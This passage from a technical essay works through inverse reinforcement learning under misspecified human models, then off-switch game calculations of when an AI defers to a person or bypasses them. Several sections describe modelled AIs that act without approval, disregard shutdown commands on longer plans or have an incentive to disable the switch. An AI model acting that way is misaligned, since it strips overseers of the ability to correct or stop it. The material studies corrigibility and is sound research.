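The third planner, maximum causal entropy, maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for the randomness of its choices. It differs from noisy rationality when one option leads to further options. Suppose option A gives an outcome worth 1, while option B leads to a choice between two outcomes worth 0.9 each. With α at 1, the planner values B at 0.9 plus the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.59, and picks it 64% of the time. A noisily rational person with β at 1 picks B slightly less than half the time. The two planners still leave exactly the same ambiguity.

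This remaining ambiguity is harmless while nothing changes, since all the reward functions in the group rank policies the same way. It matters when an AI applies what it has learned to a different situation. If herons start to appear on nine walks in ten, the walk is worth 1.8, 0.2 and −6.2 under the three accounts of the walker. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to results, however slight, the group contains reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders. A change in the discount rate has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

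### Learning the planner from several tasks

An AI could instead assume that a person uses the same planner for many tasks and that only the reward function changes. Suppose the dieter faces the same menu before a wedding, after it and while training for a race, and orders differently each time. This rules out the indifferent planner, because its policy never changes. The greedy planner still fits, because for each period some reward function gives a value of 1 to whatever the dieter did.

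The negated pair survives too. Write R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the dieter's true reward functions in the three periods, p for their planner and πᵢ for what they do in period i. For every i, the negated pair gives the same behaviour:

(−p)(−Rᵢ) = p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ

A hundred more periods would not help, because the minus signs cancel in each one. Negation is one example of a general problem. For any one-to-one swap of reward functions, a planner that undoes the swap before planning will produce the same behaviour from the swapped reward functions as the original planner does from the original ones. If the AI assumes only that the dieter's planner is the same in every period, it can infer that the dieter's wants changed between periods, but not what they were in any of them.

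Assuming the planner is close to optimal rules out negation. Let M and m be the highest and lowest reward any policy could get under the true reward function, and suppose the person's regret is at most a share δ of M − m. Under the negated reward function, the same policy's regret is the amount by which its true reward exceeds m, which is at least (1 − δ)(M − m). If δ is less than one half, this is more than δ(M − m), so the negated pair violates the assumption.

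The weak-willed dieter of the previous section gets one choice right out of two, so their regret is exactly half the range, and an assumption with δ below one half would rule out the account that most people find natural. If the dieter also chooses a sensible lunch, their regret falls to a third of the range. An AI that sets δ at 0.4 would then accept the weak-willed pair and reject its negation, whose regret is two thirds. But it would also accept the greedy pair, which has no regret because the dieter wants the cake. Near-optimality therefore settles the direction of someone's wants but doesn't show which of their choices are mistakes. It does limit the loss from not knowing, since an AI that copied the dieter would lose at most a share δ of what was at stake.

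Knowing the reward function on some tasks is more informative. Suppose an AI knows that an action is worth 10 to someone and sees them allow it 88% of the time. If the person is noisily rational, their β must be about 5. If they allow another action 73% of the time, that action must be worth about 5. Without the known task, the AI could only have inferred that the second action's value was about equal to β, which would be unknown. The known task also rules out the negated pair, in which the first action would be worth −10.

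This calculation carries β from one task to another, and evidence from the known task can't justify that step. A planner has an output for every possible reward function, and a few known tasks test it on only a few of them. Someone may be very reliable when approving invoices and very unreliable when deciding whether to eat cake. Specifying the known rewards also requires normative assumptions. A designer who tells the AI that the person was trying to win a game of chess is making one, though it is often easy to accept.

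### Naming the bias

A designer who knows roughly what kind of mistake people make can restrict the planner to a family of planners that make it. The best-studied family concerns how people weigh the future. Most models use exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Behavioural research better supports hyperbolic discounting, which weights it by 1/(1 + kt). Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer.

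*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 from going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

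Even when the rate of discounting is known, a person can act on such preferences in several ways. A resolute person makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, so they join and exercise. A naïve person makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change their mind, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees that they won't exercise, so they don't join. All three would act the same way if discounting were exponential.

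Even if the AI knows that the person is naïve, that k is 1, and how noisy their choices are, it can't tell the gym-goer above from one who wants quite different things.

| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 2 |
| Afterwards | 30 | −6 |
| Joining, as valued at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, as valued after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with no discounting | 13 | −3 |

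The alternative person likes having a membership, quite likes the exercise and hates the aching that follows. Going home is worth 0 to both people, so they face the same comparison at each decision and choose with the same frequencies. But an AI that gave all their days equal weight would push the first person to go into the gym and keep the second one out.

Skalse and Abate show that for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds in any environment that eventually ends and where actions affect what comes next, unless the person's discounting and exponential discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Naming the bias correctly lets the AI predict the person's behaviour and rules out the pairs with any other bias, but it does not determine what would be best for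 the person without the bias, which the AI needs to know to help them.

Economists met a related problem when they modelled decisions spread over time, such as when to replace a bus engine. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices alone do not determine the discount factor, so the analyst needs a restriction from outside the data. Typically, the analyst assumes that some variable affects a person's prospects but not their present reward. For instance, if shoppers stock up today because a shop has announced a price rise for next month, their reaction shows how much weight they give to next month. The analyst has to assume that the announcement doesn't change how much they enjoy today's shopping.

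### What a wrong planner costs

Researchers warned about wrong assumptions before they had theorems about them. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. The work has a reward of −1, and the learner has to infer her reward for finishing. If it assumes she is rational apart from some random noise, after six days it is very confident that the reward for finishing is too small to justify the work. When she does the task on the last day, its estimate jumps back to about where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

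Steinhardt and Evans also worried that long plans would make errors hard to notice. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal does better only if its other flaws make it wrong on less than 1% of days.

Later simulations suggest that assuming the wrong planner can affect reward inference more than the biases themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, inferred rewards from simulated people with various biases, once with the correct planner and once with noisy rationality as a default. Using the default harmed inference far more than any difference between biases did. In one case, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward. The learner, assuming noisy rationality, inferred that a distant reward, which the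 person could not see, was not much better than the near one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out when it is harmless for an AI to assume one planner while the person uses another. The AI finds a reward function that explains the person's policy under the assumed planner. The looser of the paper's two standards requires this reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies the same way.

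The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard. Under the looser one, a learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right best policies as long as the person is most likely to take the best action in every state and takes every other action at least occasionally. The weak-willed dieter fails this test because they always eat the cake. Someone who likes soup best and salad second, but orders soup 60% of the time, a sandwich 30% and salad 10%, passes it. They fail the stricter standard, though, because the learner ranks the sandwich above the salad. Under that standard, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β, and maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong value of its weight α.

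A wrong β does not change the ranking here, because halving every reward cancels the effect of doubling β on behaviour. The error therefore changes only the overall scale of the reward function. That scale does affect how often the AI expects the person to be wrong, and so whether it defers. Under the optimality model, behaviour provides no information about scale, so an error cannot be absorbed there and can change the ranking.

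None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to results. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily. They suggested that a nearly correct rate would presumably give a nearly correct reward function, but they could not test this because their standards were all-or-nothing.

### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

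To find out, they needed a measure of distance between reward functions. The ordinary one, which compares the numbers directly, is misleading. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers enormously and the ranking of policies not at all, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called the STARC distance, which they calculate in three steps:

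1. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest numbers, measured by the sum of their squares.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

For a single choice of lunch, the first step amounts to subtracting the average value. Soup, salad and sandwich worth 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length of that vector gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The eater who swaps the values of salad and sandwich has 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The distance between these two eaters is 0.5. Someone with values of 4, 2 and 0 is at distance 0 from the first eater, and someone with values of 0, 1 and 2 is at distance 1, the maximum. Someone who doesn't care what they eat is at distance 0.5 from anyone who does.

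The distance also limits how much harm an AI can do. Suppose the AI switches to a policy that scores at least as well as its current one under the inferred reward function. The resulting loss in true reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Some such switch causes a loss of at least another constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that a large relative loss is possible.

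If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one by this measure. This holds whenever the environment isn't trivial and shaping leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged, as it does for all three standard planners.

Skalse and Abate explain the result with an environment of three states, in which an agent can go straight to the last state or visit another on the way. Suppose a person leaving work can go straight home, for 0, or call at a pharmacy first. The detour is worth −8 and the medicine they bring home is worth 10. The person discounts the second part of the trip by 0.9, so calling at the pharmacy is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the frequency with which they do it reveals that 1. An AI that knows β but assumes a discount of 0.91 looks for rewards that satisfy

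detour + 0.91 × medicine = 1

with going home still at 0. A detour worth −909 and medicine worth 1,000 will do, because −909 + 910 = 1. The AI has explained the person's behaviour perfectly. But at the person's own discount of 0.9, these rewards make the pharmacy trip worth −909 + 900 = −9, so they recommend going straight home. There is only one real choice in this environment, and the inferred reward function gets it backwards, which puts it at distance 1 from the truth. Making the two discounts closer only means that the example needs bigger numbers.

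The AI could instead judge the trip at its own discount of 0.91, and with these rewards it would then recommend the pharmacy, but the same problem would arise with other people. Someone with a detour worth 901 and medicine worth −1,000 also behaves as if the trip were worth 1, yet at 0.91 the trip is worth −9 under their true rewards.

Both cases are rather contrived, and a learner need not choose rewards of −909 and 1,000. A learner that preferred small numbers would settle on about 0.35 for the detour, 0.32 for the medicine and −0.35 for going straight home. With those rewards, going to the pharmacy is the better choice at either discount. Skalse and Abate present their analysis as a worst case and discuss how knowing which rewards are likely could soften it. The theorem removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a learner would go wrong.

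A wrong belief about how actions lead to results is just as damaging. Their example is a grid whose floor is either dry, so that a step right goes right, or slippery, so that it is equally likely to go right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite values for moves left. On the slippery floor, a step right averages 1 under both functions. On the dry floor, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

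Skalse and Abate also consider someone whose behaviour differs very slightly from what the assumed planner predicts. If a noisily rational person prefers tea to coffee by a hundredth of β, they choose tea 50.25% of the time. If they prefer coffee by the same amount, they choose tea 49.75% of the time. These two preferences are at distance 1, yet a deviation of half a percentage point makes one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward function has this weakness. Requiring the reward numbers to be large doesn't remove it, because shaping can make the numbers large without making the person care more. The proof depends on people who are almost indifferent between all their policies. If the AI can assume that people's wants, after the first of the three steps above, are neither very faint nor unlimited in strength, then under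 noisy rationality small enough deviations produce small distances.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more encouraging conclusion, though they too begin with a worst case. They prove that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a person can accept or refuse an action worth 20β to them. A model that treats them as noisily rational predicts that they will refuse it about twice in a billion times. But this person sometimes presses the wrong button, and so refuses it once in a thousand times. An AI using the model would infer from this refusal rate that the action is worth only 6.9β. It would infer the same value if the action were worth 200β, even though the model's prediction is off by no more than a tenth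 of a percentage point in either case.

The model predicts nearly the same behaviour for a very wide range of rewards, so a tiny change in behaviour moves the estimate a long way. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's condition, strong log-concavity, rules this out. Let L(θ) be the average logarithm of the probability that the AI's model gives to the person's choices if their reward function has parameters θ. The AI's estimate, θ̂, is the value that maximises L. Strong log-concavity means that L curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it has one clear peak and moving away from it always makes the fit noticeably worse.

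The bound then takes two steps. Let θ* be the true parameters. Because of the curvature, L(θ̂) exceeds L(θ*) by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. And no model can fit the person's choices better, on average, than the true frequencies of those choices do. So L(θ̂) exceeds L(θ*) by at most K, the amount by which the true frequencies beat the AI's model when it has the right reward. K measures the error in the human model, and it follows that

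(distance between θ̂ and θ*)² ≤ 2K/c

In the yes-or-no decision, suppose the action is certain to be worth between −2β and 2β. Measuring worth in units of β, the curvature is at least 0.105, and the squared error is at most about 19 times K. For example, if the action is worth 1, the model predicts that the person will agree 73% of the time. If the person really agrees 70% of the time, K is about 0.0024, and the bound limits the error to 0.21. The AI infers a worth of 0.85, an error of 0.15. If the action could be worth as much as 20, the multiplier would be about a billion instead of 19, and the bound would be useless.

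A corollary is that, under the same condition, the reward error shrinks as the assumed discount rate approaches the true one. This seems to be exactly what Skalse and Abate rule out. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested the theory in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft, using simulated people and data from ten real people. More accurate human models gave more accurate rewards, which is consistent with the bound. Ten people are too few to show that human biases are usually of the benign kind, but the tests suggest that the worst case is not typical.

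Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan do not establish whether it normally holds. They also object that the bound measures error by ordinary distance and relies on a single reward function fitting the data best, which rarely happens. These objections are fair, but they show that the bound is limited, not that it is false. The pharmacy trip is consistent with both results.

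Suppose the AI already knows that the medicine is worth 10 and that going straight home is worth 0, and only has to learn the detour's value. With the wrong discount of 0.91, it solves detour + 9.1 = 1 and gets −8.1 instead of −8. With a discount of 0.95, it gets −8.5. The error is ten times the gap between the assumed and true discounts, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes, as in the corollary. If the AI has to learn the medicine's value too, it can raise one value and lower the other without changing the fit. L is then flat in that direction, so c is zero and there is no bound.

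The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of distance. Suppose the detour is worth −8.95, so the person prefers the pharmacy by only 0.05. An AI that assumes a discount of 0.91 infers −9.05, which makes the trip worth −0.05 at the person's own discount. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the AI could hardly be more wrong, because it gets the only choice backwards. By ordinary distance, it is wrong by 0.1, and following its advice would leave the person 0.05 worse off. Ordinary distance is the better guide here because it is in units the person cares about. It would be a poor guide if the AI had many such choices to make and nothing larger to weigh them against.

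A small error in the human model does little harm if the AI has few unknowns to learn and the person's choices respond clearly to each of them. A designer can meet both conditions by restricting the reward function, but behaviour may not reveal whether the restriction is correct. Suppose the medicine is actually worth 20 and the detour −17. An AI that has the right discount but assumes the medicine is worth 10 infers that the detour is worth −8, and it predicts every trip to the pharmacy correctly. If it then considers sending the person on the same detour for a parcel worth 10, it expects them to gain 1, but they would lose 8.

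## Calculations of how errors about human rationality change the incentive to defer

An AI with a wrong model of a person can misread what they want. It can also stop consulting them, even if it is right about how likely an action is to be good. The off-switch game is simple enough that we can calculate how large an error about the person must be to change the AI's decision, and how much expected value is lost as a result.

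### Misjudging how often a person errs

In the running example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 10 = 7 − 10ε

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the AI waits only if it believes ε is below 0.3. This is because the AI would be wrong 30% of the time if it acted without asking, so it gains by waiting only if the person is wrong less often. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − ε), and the AI waits only if it believes ε is below both p and 1 − p.

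A wrong belief about ε does no harm unless it puts the AI on the wrong side of the threshold.

| True ε | Believed ε | The AI's move | Expected value | Value of the better move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Acts | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Waits | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Waits | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

These losses count only the value of the action. In the first row, a competent person has also lost the chance to press the switch, but the game's payoffs don't include that loss.

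The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. Wängberg and colleagues show that the AI's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions and of bad ones, and the person's reliability with each. Their result holds for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. In the running example, let a be the chance that the person stops a good action and b the chance that they let a bad one through. Waiting is worth 7(1 − a) − 3b, which exceeds the value of acting by

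3 − 7a − 3b

Someone who approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, which makes the difference zero. Waiting for them has the same result as acting, so the AI has no reason to bypass them. Someone who catches every bad action but also stops half of the good ones has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and the difference is −0.5. The AI therefore does better to bypass this person because they are too cautious, even though they would let no harm through.

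People probably make more mistakes as proposals get more complicated. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider an AI that asks for approval of a whole plan, and argue that it will be increasingly willing to disregard shutdown commands as its plans get longer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it.) Suppose a person misjudges each step of a plan with probability 0.1, and a single misjudged step makes their verdict wrong. Their verdict will then be wrong for about 27% of three-step plans and 34% of four-step plans. With the odds and stakes of the running example, an AI would wait for approval of a three-step plan but go ahead without it on a four-step plan.

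Freedman and Gleave suggest that the AI ask about one small step at a time, which keeps the error rate low but uses up the person's attention. A household robot that checked before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

They also warn about the opposite error, in which an AI believes that a fallible person is rational. Such an AI defers, but it trusts the person's approval too much, even when the action is harmful. If the true error rate is 10%, one approval should raise the probability that the action is good from 0.7 to about 0.95. An AI that thinks the person never errs becomes certain that the action is good and has no further reason to ask about it.

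Even an AI that knows the true error rate soon stops asking. After that one approval, its own guess has about a 4.5% chance of being wrong, while the person's next answer has a 10% chance, so it prefers to act. In this model the AI defers only while its own judgement is worse than the person's, and anything it learns can end its deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. An AI with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can, and only then decide whether to act.

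### Uncertainty against error: Theorem 2

Most actions have more than two possible values. Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game* covers an AI whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of the person's policy, or how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. C is a correction, in which the person overrides what the AI would have done by itself.

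The proof uses a property of the normal distribution. If f is its density, the slope of f at any value u is −(u − μ)f(u)/σ². Integrating by parts then gives

E[(U − μ)π(U)] = σ² E[π′]

so waiting, which is worth E[π(U)U], is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. To get Δ, subtract the value of the AI's best alternative. If μ is zero or more, this is acting, worth μ, and the subtraction leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). The quantity 1 − E[π] is the chance that the person presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, worth 0, and what is left is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. Now E[π] is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead. In both cases μ's size is multiplied by the chance that the person overrides the AI, which gives the theorem.

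|μ| Pr(C) is what the AI would expect to lose if the corrections were random. σ²E[π′] is what the AI gains because the person's decisions depend on how good the action is. This gain is zero if the AI is certain of U, or if the person's decisions have nothing to do with U. If the person is, on average, more likely to stop better actions, E[π′] is negative and the AI never waits.

For a noisily rational person, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. This is small when the noise level β is high. It is also small when the person almost always gives the same answer, because π(1 − π) is then close to zero. When μ is zero, random corrections lose nothing on average, so the AI waits for anyone whose decisions respond to U at all.

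In the example of the toddler in the driverless car, everything counts against waiting, because the car is confident that it should drive to school and the toddler's decisions hardly depend on whether it should. If continuing the trip is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the toddler's β is 50, the toddler presses the switch about 45% of the time. The expected loss from these corrections is 4.50 and the gain is 0.02, so Δ is about −4.48. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

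The theorem is less reassuring about adults than that remark suggests. If the passenger is a careful adult with a β of 1, who would wrongly stop a trip worth 10 about once in 22,000 times, Δ is still slightly negative, at about −0.002. With a perfectly rational adult, Δ is positive, but only about a ten-millionth. A car this certain that the trip is worthwhile gains almost nothing by waiting for anybody, so even very small errors by the passenger make it bypass them.

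A less confident AI tolerates much more error. Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 2, so that the action is harmful about 31% of the time. The person perceives U with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s, and approves the action if the value they perceive is positive. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive an exact formula for errors of this kind. Writing r for √(σ² + s²), φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the standard normal cumulative probability, it reduces here to

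Δ = (σ²/r) φ(μ/r) − μ Φ(−μ/r)

| Perception error s | Gain from responsive corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The AI stops waiting when s reaches about 3.3, more than one and a half times the AI's own uncertainty. The chance of a correction rises only from 31% to 50% across the table. Δ falls mostly because the corrections depend less and less on U.

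If s is really 2 but the AI believes it is 5, the AI acts and gets 1 when waiting would have been worth 1.17. If s is really 5 but the AI believes it is 2, it waits and gets 0.86 when acting would have been worth 1. Choosing wrongly between waiting and the best alternative always reduces the reward by the true size of Δ, so errors near the threshold lose little, though they still determine whether the person gets a say.

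### An AI that learns tastes but knows the noise

The calculations so far take the AI's beliefs about U as given. Benavoli and colleagues have the AI learn them from a set of choices the person sends it, such as which of two risottos they prefer when the recipes differ only in the amount of butter. The AI infers how much the person likes each amount, then considers replacing their usual recipe with a new one. It can make the change, leave the recipe alone, or let the person decide.

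The paper's Proposition 4.1 reproduces the earlier results in this setting, including that an AI that is certain about a fallible person's tastes never lets that person decide. If the AI is uncertain, whether it lets the person decide depends on how uncertain it is and how fallible the person is, as in the table above.

They also simulated 1,000 tastes, with 30 noisy choices from each. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. By Theorem 2, this is because relying on a single estimate amounts to setting σ to zero, which leaves only the loss from corrections. Three methods that tracked uncertainty deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty, and they liken the single-estimate method to an ordinary neural network.

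The simulated AI knew the correct noise level from the start. The game treats both that level and the distribution of possible tastes as common knowledge, though Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a real AI is unlikely to start with the right distribution. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an AI ignores its uncertainty about what a person wants, but not what happens when it is wrong or unsure about the person's errors.

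### Learning the reward and the errors together

Under noisy rationality, the chance that someone approves an action depends only on the ratio U/β. A person who approves an action 88% of the time may value it at 1 with a β of 0.5, at 10 with a β of 5, or at 100 with a β of 50.

Suppose the AI now considers a different action, which it knows is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. The record of approvals fits β values of 0.5, 5 and 50 equally well. If β is 0.5, the person will almost never misjudge the action, and if β is 5, they will misjudge it 12% of the time. The AI waits in both cases. If β is 50, they will misjudge it 45% of the time, and the AI goes ahead without them.

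The ratio is also the same for (U, β) and (−U, −β). A negative β describes someone who chooses the worse option more often than the better one. The pair (−U, −β) is the off-switch version of Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair. The same symmetry lets Wängberg and colleagues recast mistakes as reversed utilities. In their version, the AI doesn't know whether it faces a rational partner who shares its payoff or a rational opponent whose payoff is the reverse.

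The following calculation is new, but its ingredients come from these papers. An action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability. With probability q, the person is reliable and errs 10% of the time. Otherwise, they are reversed and err 90% of the time. (In the noisy-rationality model, β is about 4.55 for a reliable person and −4.55 for a reversed one.) The AI knows q, and the person's type is independent of the action's value.

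Waiting for a reliable person is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 4. Waiting for a reversed person is worth −4 by the same sum. On average, waiting is therefore worth

4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4

while acting and switching off are both worth 0. If the AI were sure that the person was reliable, Δ would be 4. When q is 0.5, Δ is 0. The AI has no idea whether the action is good or bad, which is as uncertain about the reward as it can be, and it still gains nothing by asking.

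The AI cannot find out which type of person it is dealing with by asking repeatedly. A reliable person approves a good action exactly as often as a reversed person approves a bad one, and good and bad actions are equally likely. Every sequence of answers is therefore equally probable from either type, so q does not change.

The answers do tell the AI how the two unknowns go together. After many approvals, two explanations remain. Either the action is good and the person is reliable, with probability q, or the action is bad and the person is reversed, with probability 1 − q. Acting is now worth

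10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Under both explanations the person will approve again 90% of the time, so waiting is worth nine-tenths as much as acting, or 18q − 9. Acting is therefore better whenever q is above 0.5. If each answer has an independent chance of error, the AI changes its mind very quickly when q is 0.9.

| Approvals so far | Chance the action is good | Chance the person is reliable | Acting | Waiting | Δ |
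|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| One | 0.82 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Two | 0.89 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 7.1 | −0.7 |
| Very many | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8 | 7.2 | −0.8 |

An AI that knew the person was reliable would also stop asking after two approvals, but by then it would be 99% sure that the action was good. Here the AI stops asking with an 11% chance that the action is harmful, and further approvals can't bring that chance below 10%. This doubt gives the AI no reason to wait, because the person can't resolve it by pressing or not pressing the switch.

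If q is below 0.5, the AI treats each of the person's answers as evidence for the opposite. With q at 0.4, a long run of refusals leaves a 60% chance that the action is good and the person's answers are reversed. Acting then has an expected value of 2, so the repeated refusals lead the AI to act.

The equal odds in this example simplify the algebra. Other odds do allow q to change, but for a questionable reason. Suppose the AI starts out 70% confident that the action is good and 50% confident that the person is reliable. It will treat approval as evidence that the person is reliable, because approval agrees with its own opinion, and refusal as evidence that the person is reversed. After a thousand refusals, it thinks the person is 70% likely to be reversed and the action is still 70% likely to be good, so acting is worth 4, as it was at the start. The AI would have waited for this person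 only if it had started with q above 0.75.

Someone can be reversed in this way without being wrong about everything, because q needs to cover only the decision in question. People can be consistently wrong about one kind of decision. The weak-willed dieter always eats the cake, and someone who has misread which button means "stop" will press the wrong one nearly every time. Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues' model by calling a human who minimises utility counterintuitive, which is fair if the model is describing someone's whole life but not if it describes a single kind of decision.

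A designer can reasonably set q close to 1. With q at 0.99, Δ starts at 3.92, nearly as high as it would be with a person known to be reliable. The AI's reason to defer then comes from the designer's judgement, which the record of approvals and refusals can neither confirm nor correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly calls it an engineering commitment to assume that human decisions are informative.

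An action of known value would let the AI learn whether the person is reliable. If the AI knows that another action is worth +10, the odds that the person is reliable rise ninefold each time the person approves it. Two approvals would raise q from 0.5 to about 0.99. As before, the AI would be assuming that the person is equally reliable about both actions.

### Missing facts that look like poor judgement

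A rational person can look just like the reversed person in this calculation. If the assistant in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game always asks the user, a rational user who doesn't know which type of code the assistant has will refuse on the old system and agree on the new one. These choices are always right when the code is new, but always wrong when it is old, because the user then turns down a gain of 3 on the old system and accepts a loss of 1 on the new one.

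When asked about old code, the user chooses as well as anyone could without seeing it. But an assistant that compared the user's answers with the results would calculate an error rate of 100%. If it treated this as a fact about the user's rationality, it might conclude that the user wants the opposite of what they choose.

Telling people more seems the natural remedy, and at the extreme it works. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing relevant that a rational user doesn't, always waiting is one of the best policies. Short of that, better information can reduce deference. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

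| System version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The user agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average value of 1. If the user can see the whole number, always asking would average about 1.17, but the assistant can average about 1.33 by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. The user then refuses code B only if the version is 1.0. The better-informed user therefore gets fewer chances to refuse, even though they never reason badly.

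Part of the explanation is that a user who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is type B. But Garber and colleagues find that extra information can reduce deference even when the user ignores this clue.

A lack of information can also stop an AI from asking because it expects the person to say yes. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the operator on the floor can't see. The grasp is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 on average if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so for her the grasp is worth

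0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and she would let it go ahead. Asking costs 100. A robot that expects her to approve has no reason to pay for the question, so it proceeds and probably brings the stack down.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator treats the question as a warning and stops the grasp. Tong calculates that this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than always proceeding, even though the robot sees only a 50% chance that the operator has these values. The failure depends partly on the rules of Tong's game, in which the robot can only proceed or ask. In the off-switch game, it could also switch itself off.

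### Options that a person cannot compare

People also look inconsistent when they must choose between options they have no settled way of comparing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person who scores options on two scales and, if forced to choose, combines the two scores using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.

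Suppose an AI suggests that someone move to a new flat that scores 5 points higher than their current one for quiet and 4 points lower for light. The weight they give to quiet averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight goes to light. If the weight on quiet is w, the new flat's overall advantage is 5w − 4(1 − w), or 9w − 4, which averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Over repeated forced choices, the person picks the new flat about 71% of the time.

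Now suppose the new flat is 1 point better for quiet and equally light. Its average advantage is again 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.1, and the person picks it almost every time. An AI that assumes a single scale and a fixed noise level can't fit both patterns. If it takes the 29% as an error rate, it will judge the person barely reliable enough to consult in the running example, where the threshold was 30%.

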